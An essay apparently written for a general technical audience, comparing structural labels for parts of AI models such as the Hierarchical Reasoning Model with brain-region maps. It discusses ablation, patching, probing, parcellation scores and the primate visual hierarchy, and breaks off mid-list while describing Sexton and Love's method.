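# Structural labels in learned hierarchies and the analogy with brain regions: understanding without better performance

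## What a structural label is and what it can claim

A structural label names a part of a system by its anatomy or architecture, whatever the part does. Examples are "hippocampus", "layer 12" and "high-level module". Neuroscientists used such names long before they knew what most brain regions did. AI researchers now have to work out what the parts of artificial neural networks do, because training, rather than a designer, sets the networks' weights. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that both fields share the problem of explaining how distributed machinery gives rise to complex behaviour, and that AI researchers should borrow neuroscience's methods for it.

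The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small network from 2025 that solves Sudokus, mazes and similar grid puzzles. Its designers borrowed the idea of fast and slow processing from the brain. A low-level module updates its state often, and a high-level module updates its own state once per cycle. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) compared HRM on very hard Sudokus with a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that also refines its answer over 16 steps but has a single state and no levels. The flat model solved slightly more puzzles. The hierarchy was still useful to the researchers, who could disable or replace either state separately and see what went wrong. They suggest treating hierarchy as an "inductive bias for interpretability", a design choice that helps people study the model.

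A hierarchy that doesn't improve accuracy may still improve understanding. To judge whether it does, we need to know exactly where that understanding comes from, and a label like "planner" makes this hard to see.

### Four things in one word

When an engineer labels a box in a diagram of a model "planner", the label usually covers four separate things. The first is the name itself. The second is a partition of the model's numbers into those that belong to the planner and those that don't. The third is an architectural constraint, a rule about how the part may operate. In HRM, for example, the high-level state changes only after the low-level state has changed several times. The fourth is a functional attribution, the claim that the part plans.

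Philosophers of science have worked for decades on the gap between dividing a system into parts and knowing what those parts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* credits Bechtel and Richardson's 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* with a model of discovery as reverse engineering, in which scientists take a system apart (decomposition) and then assign functions to the parts (localization). *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies this model to explainable AI and distinguishes two kinds of decomposition. Structural decomposition sorts the parts by physical features such as size and shape, while functional decomposition looks at their roles and at the subtasks that make up the system's behaviour. Localization then tries to match parts to subtasks, but a match is not guaranteed. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) draws a similar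 distinction between structural and semantic decomposition for networks that classify inputs.

The way AI researchers present their models blurs the distinction. Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models*, observe that words such as "embedding" and "attention" have become informal names for parts, and that a single diagram often supports two mental models, one of what the network does and one of the states it passes through. Some labels in these diagrams simply let the text refer to a box.

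In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott called this mistake the "wishful mnemonic." A researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes that it understands, when that still has to be shown. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's remedy, which was to call the loop "G0034" and then try to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

### What renaming changes

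The remedy costs the program nothing. Here is a program of two lines:

```
worker  = worker + planner + clue
planner = planner + worker
```

These are HRM's two update rules as Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, writes them out, minus the neural networks, so that only the sums remain. Let both variables start at 0, let `clue` be 1, and run the pair of lines twice. After the first pass both variables hold 1. After the second, `worker` holds 3 and `planner` holds 4. Now change one thing at a time:

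| Change to the program | What the change affects | `planner` after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| `planner` becomes `G0034`, `worker` becomes `G0035` | Name | 4 |
| A comment reading "makes the plan" becomes "stores the answer so far" | Functional attribution | 4 |
| Both variables become `state` | Partition | 10 |
| The first line runs three times for each run of the second | Architectural constraint | 18 |

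Renaming variables doesn't change any output, so a bare name can neither raise nor lower a model's score. Adding a comment doesn't change any output either, although a comment, unlike a bare name, can be false. Calling both variables `state` does change the result, because it merges two stores of information into one. Whether 10 or 18 is *better* than 4 is a separate question. If a hierarchical model beats a flat one, the improvement comes from the partition or constraint that the name goes with. Jolicoeur-Martineau renamed the states of the real HRM, calling the high-level state y, for the proposed answer, and the low-level state z, for the reasoning behind it, and remarked that this reinterpretation has no direct influence on the algorithm.

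Renaming a component can change what a program does if other software reads the name. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) excludes from its renaming experiments any program that looks things up by name as it runs or passes names to outside systems. Renaming a planner module, for example, would change training if the training script set a special learning rate for every parameter with "planner" in its name.

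Names affect human readers too, some more than others. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports results from an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. Uninformative names lowered accuracy only from 40.5% to 38.7% overall, but from 34.2% to 26.7% among beginners. The most experienced students did no worse without good names (40.5% with them, 44.0% without), though 50 people split into three groups is a small sample for that comparison. Misleading names also affect language models. When Shen and colleagues gave programs the variable names of unrelated programs, the models' answers often shifted toward what the borrowed names suggested.

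A name also reflects whoever chose it. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) gave programmers code with single-letter variable names and asked for better ones. They confirmed an earlier finding that two developers seldom pick the same name for the same object. Even within one paper on HRM, Rodrigues and Kang call the high-level state a "solution state" in the text and a "dynamic plan" in a figure caption. A plan is different from a partly finished solution, so an experiment that supports one description need not support the other.

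### The argument for labels as a diagnostic framework

If names do nothing for the model, how can labels help the people who study it? The reasoning has five steps.

1. A structural label gives researchers a shared address. "The high-level state after the third cycle" refers to the same set of numbers for everyone who runs the same model on the same input.
2. With a shared address, researchers can intervene on one part and leave the rest alone, and they can compare results across inputs, tasks and laboratories.
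3. Interventions and comparisons of this kind are among the main ways to find out what a part does.
4. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 requires the division into parts to make the model more accurate.
5. Therefore a division that adds nothing to accuracy can still help people understand the model.

The conclusion follows, but it is modest, because the first step holds for any division. HRM's high-level state has 512 numbers for each square of the puzzle. One could call the first 256 "north" and the rest "south", and the labels would work as addresses, but there would be little reason to expect experiments on north and south to teach us much. Each case therefore needs evidence that the labelled division matches a real difference in what the parts do, or at least matches one better than an arbitrary cut would.

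Research in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks, gives reasons to doubt that a network's structural parts match its functions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls splitting a network into neurons, attention heads or layers the naive approach, and recommends finding a better decomposition before proposing any functional roles. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), these components often fail to map cleanly onto meaningful roles. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) proposes that if ordinary architectures scatter their functions, designers should impose constraints that keep each function in one place, since a system is more interpretable the more it supports localisation. These positions are compatible, because the doubts concern divisions that engineers adopted for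 convenience in building and training, while the proposal concerns divisions designed for later study. HRM's hierarchy fits neither description neatly, since its designers meant it to improve reasoning and others then found it convenient for experiments.

The second step has better support than the doubts might suggest. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's high-level state carries the evolving solution in Sudoku, whereas in mazes the low-level state carries most of the intermediate path. The label "high-level" therefore doesn't reliably describe what the state does, but it does identify the same part of the model in both tasks. Without that fixed reference, researchers could not have seen that the function had moved from one state to the other.

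### Four ways to test a labelled part

Ablation means removing or disabling a part to see what changes. In the two-line program, resetting `planner` to zero between the two passes lowers the final result from 4 to 2, while resetting `worker` lowers it only to 3. Researchers can also train a new model without the part, which tests something different because the remaining parts may learn to do its job.

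A matched baseline is a comparison model that lacks the structure in question but has the same number of parameters, computation, data and tuning. The flat transformer in Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku comparison is close to this, with the same training data as HRM, a similar number of parameters and broadly similar settings. The match is imperfect because the researchers trained the transformer themselves but took HRM ready-made from its public release.

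A trained model may depend heavily on its high-level state and still perform no better than a model that never had one. Ablation tests for dependence and comparison with a matched baseline tests for advantage, so their results can differ without contradiction. Similarly, a tricycle is hard to ride with a wheel removed, but that doesn't show whether tricycles are better than bicycles. Distinguishing dependence from advantage resolves much of the opening puzzle.

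Patching replaces an internal state with one from another input or time step, to test what that state carries. With a `clue` of 5, the two-line program ends at 20. If we copy the value of `planner` from this run into the original run after the first pass, the original ends at 12 instead of 4. If we copy `worker` instead, it ends at 8. So both variables carry the second run's clue forward, and `planner` has the larger influence on the result.

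A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal state. Probes on HRM's high-level state predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a square in a Sudoku broke the rule against repeated digits in a row. But a state can contain information that the model doesn't use. When Rodrigues and Kang deleted the directions their probes had identified, HRM's performance changed about as little as when they deleted random directions.

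### Brain regions and built modules

This resembles how neuroscientists study the brain. Anatomists mark off a region by how its tissue looks and name it. Neurologists then observe what patients lose when an injury destroys that region, much as AI researchers set a module's state to zero and observe what changes.

Researchers in both fields are also tempted to treat a map of the parts as an explanation of what the parts do. He and colleagues use David Marr's three levels of analysis to distinguish the two. A cash register performs addition (the computation) by adding the last digits first and carrying (the algorithm), using gears or chips (the implementation). A structural label describes the implementation, while "planner" is a claim about the algorithm. A description at one level can leave much unexplained at another. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C.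 elegans*, but He and colleagues point out that the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

The analogy is weak at its starting point, though, because engineers write the boundary between HRM's two modules into the code, while anatomists have to search for the boundaries of brain regions and may not succeed. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe such a failure in the case of the cortical column. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and found vertical groups of cells with similar responses. The responses shifted abruptly about every half millimetre, but stained slices of the tissue showed no boundaries between columns.

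When anatomists find a sharp boundary in tissue, they have some reason to suspect that evolution or development treated the two sides differently, and so to expect them to have different functions. A boundary in code certainly exists, but it is evidence only of what a designer intended, and training may not have produced the intended difference. Engineers can, however, build the same model without the boundary and compare the two, an experiment for which neuroscience has no real equivalent.

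### Judging a label by its purpose

Haueis and Margulies, a philosopher and a neuroscientist, offer a criterion that applies to both kinds of label. They treat scientific concepts as tools that succeed or fail relative to an epistemic goal: describing, classifying, explaining or predicting a phenomenon. A new concept does well if it captures a property that matters for the goal and other researchers can apply it in new settings. Researchers should retire an old concept if it keeps failing at its central goal even after methods have improved.

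By this standard, the cortical column has had mixed success. The concept was mainly meant to identify a building block of the cortex, a discrete module that performs the same computation everywhere. Besides the missing boundaries, many cortical areas lack columnar responses, and the columns vary between species and even between individuals. One well-known type of column in the visual cortex was absent in 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined. Haueis and Margulies conclude that the concept has failed in the search for a building block but remains useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a new imaging technique works. When scientists do replace a failed concept, the new one must avoid the old problems to be more than a new label.

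A poor name can even be useful for a while. "Default mode network" refers to a group of brain regions that become less active when people turn to a demanding task. "Default mode" comes from a measure of oxygen use that does not distinguish these regions from the rest of the brain. Haueis and Margulies think the vagueness helped because researchers could keep considering several rival ideas about the network's function until they could tie the concept to a cognitive property.

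For HRM, the criterion means that "high-level module" can fail as an explanation of the model's scores and still succeed as a guide to where its solutions form. This risks being too lenient, because researchers can always choose an easier goal after a label fails at the first one. Haueis and Margulies's advice to state the goals explicitly protects against this only if researchers state them before they see the results. Understanding also needs a measure as definite as a test score. A reasonable one is interpretive value, which is how much better people can predict or explain the model with a set of labels than with scrambled labels or arbitrary ones such as "north" and "south".

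## Region names in the brain: anatomical maps tested against function

In the early 1900s the German neuropsychiatrist Korbinian Brodmann stained thin slices of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, to make its cells visible under a microscope. The cells lie in layers, and Brodmann drew borders where the layering changed abruptly, then numbered each enclosed area. These numbers are purely structural labels. Area 17 turned out to be where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, but its name contains as little information about vision as McDermott's "G0034" does about understanding.

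Researchers later assigned functions to the areas, largely by studying patients with brain injuries. Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, became known as the area that produces speech because people with damage there lost their speech. According to Nautilus' *The Brain Might Not Function Like We Thought It Did*, Brodmann's divisions are still standard references for researchers and clinicians.

The simplest use of a region's name is to report where something happened. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in many thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. A researcher who averages the voxels by region has far fewer numbers to analyse and can compare them with another laboratory's. Zhi, King and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance‐controlled boundary coefficient*, call this reduction the main function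 of a parcellation, a map that divides the brain into regions. Names also let researchers pool studies. Databases such as BrainMap and Neurosynth hold results from thousands of experiments, and a user can retrieve, for example, every experiment with a peak of activity in the hippocampus.

To report a location in the brain, people need only a border that everyone can find. Surgeons must also predict what a patient will lose if they remove a piece of tissue, and traditional maps have proved less reliable for this. *Unlocking the mind*, a review of brain surgery on awake patients, describes remarkable recoveries after damage to regions that doctors once thought indispensable. Surgeons can test tissue directly by briefly disabling a spot with an electrode while the patient is awake and watching what changes.

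Like surgery, hypotheses such as "this region detects conflict" require the region's border to enclose tissue with a particular function. Neuroscientists can now measure whether it does.

### The lobules of the cerebellum

The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure under the back of the brain, is a good test case. Deep fissures divide it into ten lobules, numbered I to X, and the folding is similar across species. Its cell structure is nearly the same everywhere, so Brodmann's method helps little, and researchers have mostly summarised their data by lobule. King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery*, tested whether function changes at these fissures.

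Researchers trained 24 healthy adults for about ten hours and then scanned them in four sessions. The participants performed 26 tasks with 47 conditions in total, including tapping finger sequences, doing arithmetic, judging what other people believed, watching film clips and resting. The researchers split the tasks into two overlapping sets and included every task in a set once in each scanning run, so that they all shared a baseline. This produced about five and a half hours of data per person and, for each voxel, a profile of how strongly it responded to each condition.

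If a fissure separates tissue with different functions, two voxels on opposite sides of it should have less similar response profiles than two voxels on the same side. But nearby points in the brain respond alike whether or not a border runs between them, and points in the same region tend to be closer together than points in different regions. When Zhi and colleagues divided the cortex at random into 162 parcels, pairs of points in the same parcel were 14.5 mm apart on average, and pairs in neighbouring parcels were 25.5 mm apart. Even randomly drawn regions would therefore seem functionally distinct in this comparison.

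### Comparing pairs at equal distance

The distance-controlled boundary coefficient (DCBC) removes this unfair advantage. Zhi and colleagues calculate it in four steps.

1. Obtain a functional profile for every point, such as its responses to many tasks.
2. Measure the distance between the two points in each pair, and sort the pairs into bins of nearly equal distance. For the cortex, bins 1 mm wide, up to a distance of 35 mm, work well.
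3. Within each bin, average the correlation between profiles for pairs inside a region, do the same for pairs that straddle a border, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Average these differences over all the bins, giving more weight to bins with plenty of pairs of both kinds. A bin with *w* pairs within regions and *b* pairs across borders gets a weight proportional to *wb* / (*w* + *b*).

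A random map scores zero on average, no matter how many regions it has. A positive score means the borders fall where function changes, and a negative score means they tend to cut through tissue that works together.

Two hypothetical borders, A and B, each have 100 pairs of points 5 mm apart, with 80 pairs within a region and 20 across the border. Each also has 100 pairs 20 mm apart, with 20 within a region and 80 across the border. Border A makes no difference to function, so the similarity between paired points there depends only on distance.

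| Average correlation | A, within | A, across | B, within | B, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs 5 mm apart | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Pairs 20 mm apart | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| All pairs together | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

If we ignore distance, the gap between "within" and "across" is 0.24 for A and 0.35 for B, so A's meaningless border looks about two-thirds as good as B's real one. Once we match the distances, A scores 0 in both bins, while B scores 0.15 in one and 0.10 in the other. The bins have equal weight (80 × 20 / 100 = 16 each), so B's DCBC is the average, 0.125.

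### How the lobules scored

King and colleagues used an earlier version of the measure, with wider bins and no weighting. The average correlation between profiles was 0.28 for pairs within a lobule and 0.25 for pairs in different lobules, giving a DCBC of 0.03. The difference was statistically significant but very small.

The scores behind the average varied widely between fissures, and a fissure's anatomical rank was a poor guide to its importance for function. The fissure between lobules VI and VII scored 0.152. The primary fissure, which anatomists treat as the first main division of the cerebellum, scored only 0.068, and the border between Crus I and Crus II, two large parts of lobule VII, scored 0.

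The team then drew its own map of ten regions from the task data. It scored 0.159 on those data, but a map is bound to fit the data it came from. For a fairer test, the team drew the map from one set of tasks and scored it on the tasks found only in the other set, where it still reached 0.130. Three maps that other researchers had made from scans of people at rest scored between 0.097 and 0.109 on the same data. The new map also scored higher than these three in a separate group of 186 people.

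The functional map is less definitive than these scores might suggest. Versions with 7 and 17 regions scored 0.121 and 0.133, and King and colleagues accept that there are several equivalent ways to divide the cerebellum. Only 27.7% of the variance in activity patterns was shared across people. A map made from one person's data predicted that person's borders better than the group map did, but required almost three hours of scanning. Because no task involved moving the feet, the group map is uncertain in lobules I to IV, which other studies link to foot movements.

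### Folds and functions in the cortex

Zhi and colleagues applied the refined measure to 15 widely used maps of the cortex. The scores below come from the same battery of tasks.

| Basis of the map | DCBC |
|---|---|
| Activity at rest (nine maps) | 0.077 on average, 0.133 at best |
| Activity at rest combined with anatomy (two maps) | 0.048 and 0.028 |
| Folds alone (three maps) | 0.011, −0.007 and −0.022 |

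The fold-based maps did no better overall than random ones, and the lowest score was reliably below zero. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to the central sulcus, a deep groove that separates the primary motor cortex from the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Every anatomical map has a border there. Functional maps usually divide this area into foot, hand and mouth zones, each of which spans the groove. The anatomical border therefore splits tissue whose activity rises and falls together.

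Yet one side of the groove sends commands to the hand and the other receives sensation from it. Both are active at the same times, so their activity profiles across a set of tasks look alike. A low DCBC shows that a border doesn't separate tissue with different patterns of activity, but it can't show that both sides perform the same computation.

These scores aren't evidence against Brodmann's areas, which are defined by cells, because the three maps follow folds. Zhi and colleagues say that their results don't make cell-based maps less valuable. Finding regions with consistent anatomy and finding regions with uniform activity are separate goals that sometimes conflict.

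### Recording single neurons in the mouse

Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026) at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden tested cell-based borders more directly in *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*. They recorded 24,248 neurons in awake mice, about half of them in the prefrontal cortex. This front part of the brain is important for decisions and emotion, and anatomists divide it into subregions by cell structure. The recordings covered 11 of these subregions.

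For each neuron, the team measured how fast it fired, how irregular the gaps between its spikes were, and whether successive gaps tended to be similar in length. They used these three measures to sort the most common kind of neuron into eight types. Then they divided the subregions into 42 small patches, each with about 200 such neurons, and grouped patches that had a similar mix of types. If the subregions were functional units, patches from the same subregion should have ended up together. This happened only in the infralimbic area. Other groups crossed the anatomical borders and appeared in several separate places.

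Responses to tones did not follow the borders either. To study decisions, the team used International Brain Laboratory recordings from mice that turned a small wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. Of 16,148 prefrontal neurons, 1,109 fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel. These neurons were concentrated in a continuous, previously undefined territory that covered parts of several subregions.

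Connections predicted function better than cell structure did. Earlier researchers had ranked patches of the mouse prefrontal cortex by their inputs and outputs, much as others had ranked areas of the visual cortex. Neurons tuned to the choice were more common in higher-ranked patches, with a correlation of 0.48 across 39 patches. The relationship is clear, but rank accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between patches.

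Press coverage in Nautilus went further than the paper, reporting that the brain may be organised "not according to anatomy, but according to patterns of neural firing instead". Le Merre and colleagues conclude that connectivity, rather than cell structure, shapes activity, and connections are part of anatomy. Nautilus also linked decisions to "fast, irregular bursts", but the neurons tuned to choice tended to fire fast at random intervals, without marked bursts. The study itself is limited because about 95% of its cortical neurons came from the deep layers, and Le Merre and colleagues warn that they sampled the larger subregions too coarsely to detect small, uniform areas.

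### The argument against numbered maps

Hayden (2022), in *The pernicious danger of cortical brain maps*, argues that results like these should change how neuroscientists work. Brain areas are too large, because each contains smaller parts with different functions. Face patches, for example, are clusters of cells that differ from the surrounding tissue but are smaller than the areas on traditional maps. Areas are also too small, because some functions belong to networks of distant areas, and others change gradually across the cortex without a border.

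More troublingly, Hayden argues that research based on the maps makes them look better than they are. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, responds when people face conflicting demands, so researchers who study conflict look there. Their findings lead them to study conflict there further, while researchers with other interests avoid the region for fear that conflict will confound their results. After enough years, the literature firmly associates the region with conflict, even though conflict may be a small part of what it does and other regions may contribute just as much to handling conflict.

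One example can't show how common this cycle is, but it does show why a single test that could have gone against a border is stronger evidence for it than many papers that assume it. Hayden suggests starting with a function instead. On this account, research on attention made progress because researchers asked how attention changes neural activity and spent little time looking for "the attention area".

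*The Dangers of Cortical Brain Maps*, the peer-reviewed version of Hayden's essay, has a milder title and a more generous opening than the earlier version. Hayden says that numbered areas have greatly helped neuroscientists but give an "unnecessarily constraining view" of functional anatomy. Even in the earlier version, he grants that the visual and motor areas obviously differ in function, and that locating the motor areas led to promising prosthetic devices.

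### One region, many functions

An anatomical map can draw a region's border accurately and still assign the region the wrong function. Surgery on the patient known as H.M. damaged his hippocampus and left him unable to form new memories of events, and for decades neuroscientists treated memory as the region's function. De Brigard and Gessell, in *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, list other processes that researchers have since linked to the hippocampus, including navigation, detecting novelty, constructing scenes and imagining the future. Memory also depends on other networks. Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Doesn't Think the Way You Think It Does* (2021) describes overlaps so great that the labels start to lose their meaning. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whom the article quotes, attributes the problem to the functional categories, since everyday ones such as "memory" and "perception"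 may be poor guides to how the brain divides its work.

In 2018, Sarah Genon and colleagues proposed that each region might perform one basic computation that contributes to every task the region is involved in. To find it, researchers would choose a region, use the databases to collect everything that activates it, and look for a common element. De Brigard and Gessell doubt that this will work better than the older approach of starting with a function and searching for its region.

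Pooling studies by region to find a common function takes the region's borders as given, and the cerebellum shows one way this could fail. King and colleagues found areas linked to divided attention, language and autobiographical recall within Crus I and Crus II. Anyone who pooled every study with a peak in Crus I would be mixing different functions, and might well find a common element only by making it vague enough to fit them all.

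### The case for keeping the maps

Functional borders would be poor markers of location because they move. *Structure–function relationships across scales* (Constable, 2026), a review of brain atlases, describes functional maps whose regions change shape with the task a person is doing, reliably enough that researchers can identify the task from the map. Such maps also differ from person to person, as the cerebellar data showed. An anatomical landmark such as a fissure stays in place, and a radiologist can find it without three hours of task data.

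Anatomical names are only fairly stable. Constable notes that no species has a single agreed atlas and that at least six are in common use for macaque monkeys, so a careful report has to identify the atlas its names come from. Constable closes *Structure–function relationships across scales* by advising researchers to avoid imposing fixed atlases where possible, and otherwise to state the assumptions behind them.

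Structure also constrains function, even where a particular map reflects it poorly. King and Shahshahani (2023) explain that the cerebellum's cell structure is so uniform that researchers assume its functional differences arise mainly from differences in input. If that's right, the lobules scored badly because they are defined by folds, which are the wrong feature to map, and a map of incoming connections might match function much better. Some broad divisions clearly have a biological basis. *Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* (Barker, 2026) reports that in mice lacking certain developmental genes, the sensory and motor areas disappeared and the association cortex, which supports more complex thought, expanded.

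Structure seems to constrain function more tightly in some parts of the brain than in others. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) compared the layout of activity in 414 people with the information it carried. In higher-order cortex, people had different layouts but encoded similar information. Differences in layout were associated with differences in information only in regions under strong architectural constraints, such as the sensory and motor cortex. A place name is therefore likely to be a better guide to function in the motor cortex than in the prefrontal cortex, where the mouse borders were also a poor guide. The study draws a parallel with artificial neural networks, which start from random layouts and can still learn similar representations if their architecture leaves them enough freedom.

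AI researchers who borrow the vocabulary of brain regions can also borrow the tests used on brain maps. If they draw a similar map of a language model, they need to compare its score with a random map's and test it on tasks they didn't use to draw it. The DCBC won't always transfer, because the units of most artificial networks have no physical distance between them.

Researchers who label the parts of a learned hierarchy can also do as anatomists do and keep a name after its functional meaning has failed. The border between Crus I and Crus II scored exactly zero in King and colleagues' test. Yet *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping*, a later map based on function, still uses both names to locate one of its regions, which it places in the most medial portion of Crus I and II. The names are a poor guide to what the cerebellum does, but they are useful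 for finding that region.

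## Ranking the areas of the visual cortex

A brain map divides the cortex into regions without ranking them, but neuroscientists often call some regions "higher" than others. HRM's high-level module is named in the same way. In the best-known ranking, from the 1991 paper *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, Felleman and Van Essen arranged 32 areas of the macaque cortex on ten levels.

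The idea of a visual hierarchy dates from the 1960s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied the visual cortex of cats. They proposed that cells form a chain, in which cells that detect an edge at one spot send signals to cells that detect it anywhere in a wider patch. By 1991 anatomists knew that the connections were much more complicated than a chain. Felleman and Van Essen collected reports of 305 connections among their 32 areas, almost a third of all possible connections, and most were matched by a connection in the opposite direction. If two areas send signals to each other, researchers need some other sign of which one is higher.

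### How cell layers give a direction

That sign comes from the cortex's six layers of cells, which anatomists number from the surface down. By injecting a tracer, a substance that nerve fibres carry along their length, they can see in which layers a connection begins and ends. Felleman and Van Essen sorted connections by these rules:

| Direction | Where the fibres begin | Where they end |
|---|---|---|
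| Ascending | Mostly above layer 4, or both above and below it | Mainly in layer 4 |
| Lateral | Both above and below layer 4 | In all layers about equally |
| Descending | Mostly below layer 4, or both above and below it | Mainly outside layer 4 |

An area must be above every area that sends it ascending connections, and level with any area to which it has lateral ones.

Fibres from V1 (Brodmann's area 17) to its neighbour V2 end mainly in layer 4, while the fibres that return from V2 avoid that layer, so V2 ranks above V1. Both areas send ascending connections to MT, an area that responds to motion, and receive descending ones from it, so MT ranks above both. That puts V1 on level 1, V2 on level 2 and MT on level 3. The direct connection from V1 to MT skips a level, which the rules allow.

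With all 32 areas included, MT rises to level 5. Its connections with V4, another visual area, show only that MT is level with V4 or above it. Felleman and Van Essen put areas in the lowest position that fitted, so MT shares level 5 with V4. The connections of two other areas, MIP and MDP, were so ambiguous that any lower level would have fitted equally well.

The finished diagram contradicted only three of the relationships between pairs of areas, although about 10% of the connections and relationships were irregular. For example, the fibres from area 7a to area MSTd looked descending, but the fibres running back looked lateral. Felleman and Van Essen left open whether the cortex is only roughly hierarchical or has a perfect hierarchy that anatomists had measured imperfectly.

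### Many orderings that fit equally well

Five years later, Hilgetag, O'Neill and Young (1996), in *Indeterminate organization of the visual system*, used a computer to search for orderings that broke as few of the rules as possible, and found a great many. *Anatomy of hierarchy* gives the number as 150,000 equally plausible solutions, and attributes this to the lack of any measure of distance between levels. A later review, *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks* (Hilgetag and Goulas, 2020), mentions hundreds of thousands. Each ordering breaks the rules six times, and the orderings differ substantially in the number of levels and the sequence of areas.

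The total of 150,000 orderings is less surprising given how quickly the number of possible orderings grows with the number of unranked areas. The layer rules show which of two connected areas is higher, but not by how much, and they don't directly rank unconnected areas. If two areas are both above V2 and nothing ranks them against each other, either may be higher or they may be level, so there are three possible orderings. Three such areas allow 13 orderings, seven allow 47,293 and eight allow 545,835. We would therefore get about 150,000 if the data left seven or eight areas completely unranked among themselves and fixed all the others.

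The data still rule out all but a tiny fraction of the roughly 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to rank 32 areas, counting rankings with ties. Even so, according to Hilgetag and Goulas, only V1 and V2 stay on the same level in all the best orderings.

It is safe to say that MT is higher than V1, because direct connections between the two areas support the claim. MT's exact level is less certain. It may be on level 5 in one diagram and on a different level in another that fits the data equally well. To rank two areas without a clear direct relationship, a researcher would have to check that one is above the other in all the best orderings. Some comparisons pass this test, since certain groups of areas keep their relative positions in all of them.

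More precise anatomical data could narrow the choice of rankings. In Felleman and Van Essen's data, connections with more than 70% of their cells of origin on one side of layer 4 crossed about 2.7 levels on average, while those with a more even split crossed 1.7. The exact proportion of cells in each layer might therefore indicate how far apart two areas are in the hierarchy. *Anatomy of hierarchy* recommends using such quantitative data.

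Even a unique ordering wouldn't show when each area responds. Hilgetag and Goulas report that audiences often misread the 1991 diagram as a count of steps from the eye. Counting the steps on the shortest route from the retina to each area gives a much flatter arrangement. A computer simulation based on these routes almost perfectly reproduced the times when areas first respond, whereas the 1991 levels predict them badly.

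### Two meanings of hierarchy

Burnston and Haueis, in *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*, distinguish two ideas that neuroscientists often conflate. In a representational hierarchy, higher areas represent more abstract things. For example, V1 represents the orientation of an edge at one place, while the inferotemporal cortex (IT), much further along, represents categories such as faces and hands. In a topological hierarchy, an area ranks higher the more central it is in the pattern of connections, regardless of what it represents. An area may be central because it has many connections, for instance, or because many of the shortest routes between other areas pass through it.

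Felleman and Van Essen ranked the areas entirely by their connections, yet Burnston and Haueis place the ranking in the representational tradition. The 1991 paper also suggested that a cell's position in the hierarchy might correspond to the kind of information it represents, and this reading became the influential one. Hilgetag and Goulas count four meanings of "hierarchy", including gradual changes in cell structure across the cortex and small modules nested inside larger ones.

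Burnston and Haueis describe three possible relations between abstraction and centrality. On the substantiation view, both rank the areas in the same order, and studies of connections add the anatomical detail. This view is supported by the finding that the "association areas", which neuroscientists have long thought combine information from several senses, are usually highly connected hubs. Scans of people at rest also show a gradient from the sensory areas to the default mode network, which some researchers interpret as a gradient of abstraction. That interpretation assumes that areas whose activity rises and falls together are processing related information.

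On the conflict view, centrality should replace abstraction for ranking areas. The main example is V4. It is on a middle level of the 1991 hierarchy, where on the traditional account it handles colour and complex shape, but it is among the most central areas in the whole network. Burnston and Haueis call this a direct conflict. The conflict seems weak, because an area can be on a middle level and still be highly central. V4's position is a problem only if its many connections also give it functions that a middle level shouldn't have, and Burnston and Haueis cite evidence that its functions are unusually varied.

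Single-cell recordings are a more serious problem for the representational view. In 2007 Jay Hegdé and Van Essen, who helped draw the 1991 diagram, measured how cells in V1, V2 and V4 responded to shapes of increasing complexity. If abstraction increases with level, V4 should have favoured the complex shapes and V1 the simple ones. Instead, each area contained cells that preferred shapes of every kind, and no area favoured one kind overall.

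The third option is pluralism, the view that both kinds of hierarchy are real or useful. Each might explain different processes, or be a model suited to different questions. Burnston and Haueis find a third version the most promising, in which the brain changes its organisation with the task, so that simple tasks produce a representational hierarchy and demanding ones a more interactive network. They worry that this is too permissive, and the 2007 recordings show why, since the representational hierarchy should appear when the task is looking at simple shapes.

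### Putting brain activity into an image classifier

Some of the strongest support for the representational view came from image-recognition networks. These networks process a picture through a series of computational stages called layers, the last of which outputs a category such as "car". In the 2010s, several groups found that activity in early visual areas correlated best with early layers, and activity in late areas with late layers.

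Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, objected that two signals can correlate without serving the same function. They proposed a stricter test, similar to patching. If V4 corresponds to a certain layer, the network should still reach the right answer when V4's recorded activity replaces that layer's activity.

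They used a standard network called VGG-16 and worked in three steps.

1. Show the network the same images that people or monkeys had seen, and record the activity of one layer.
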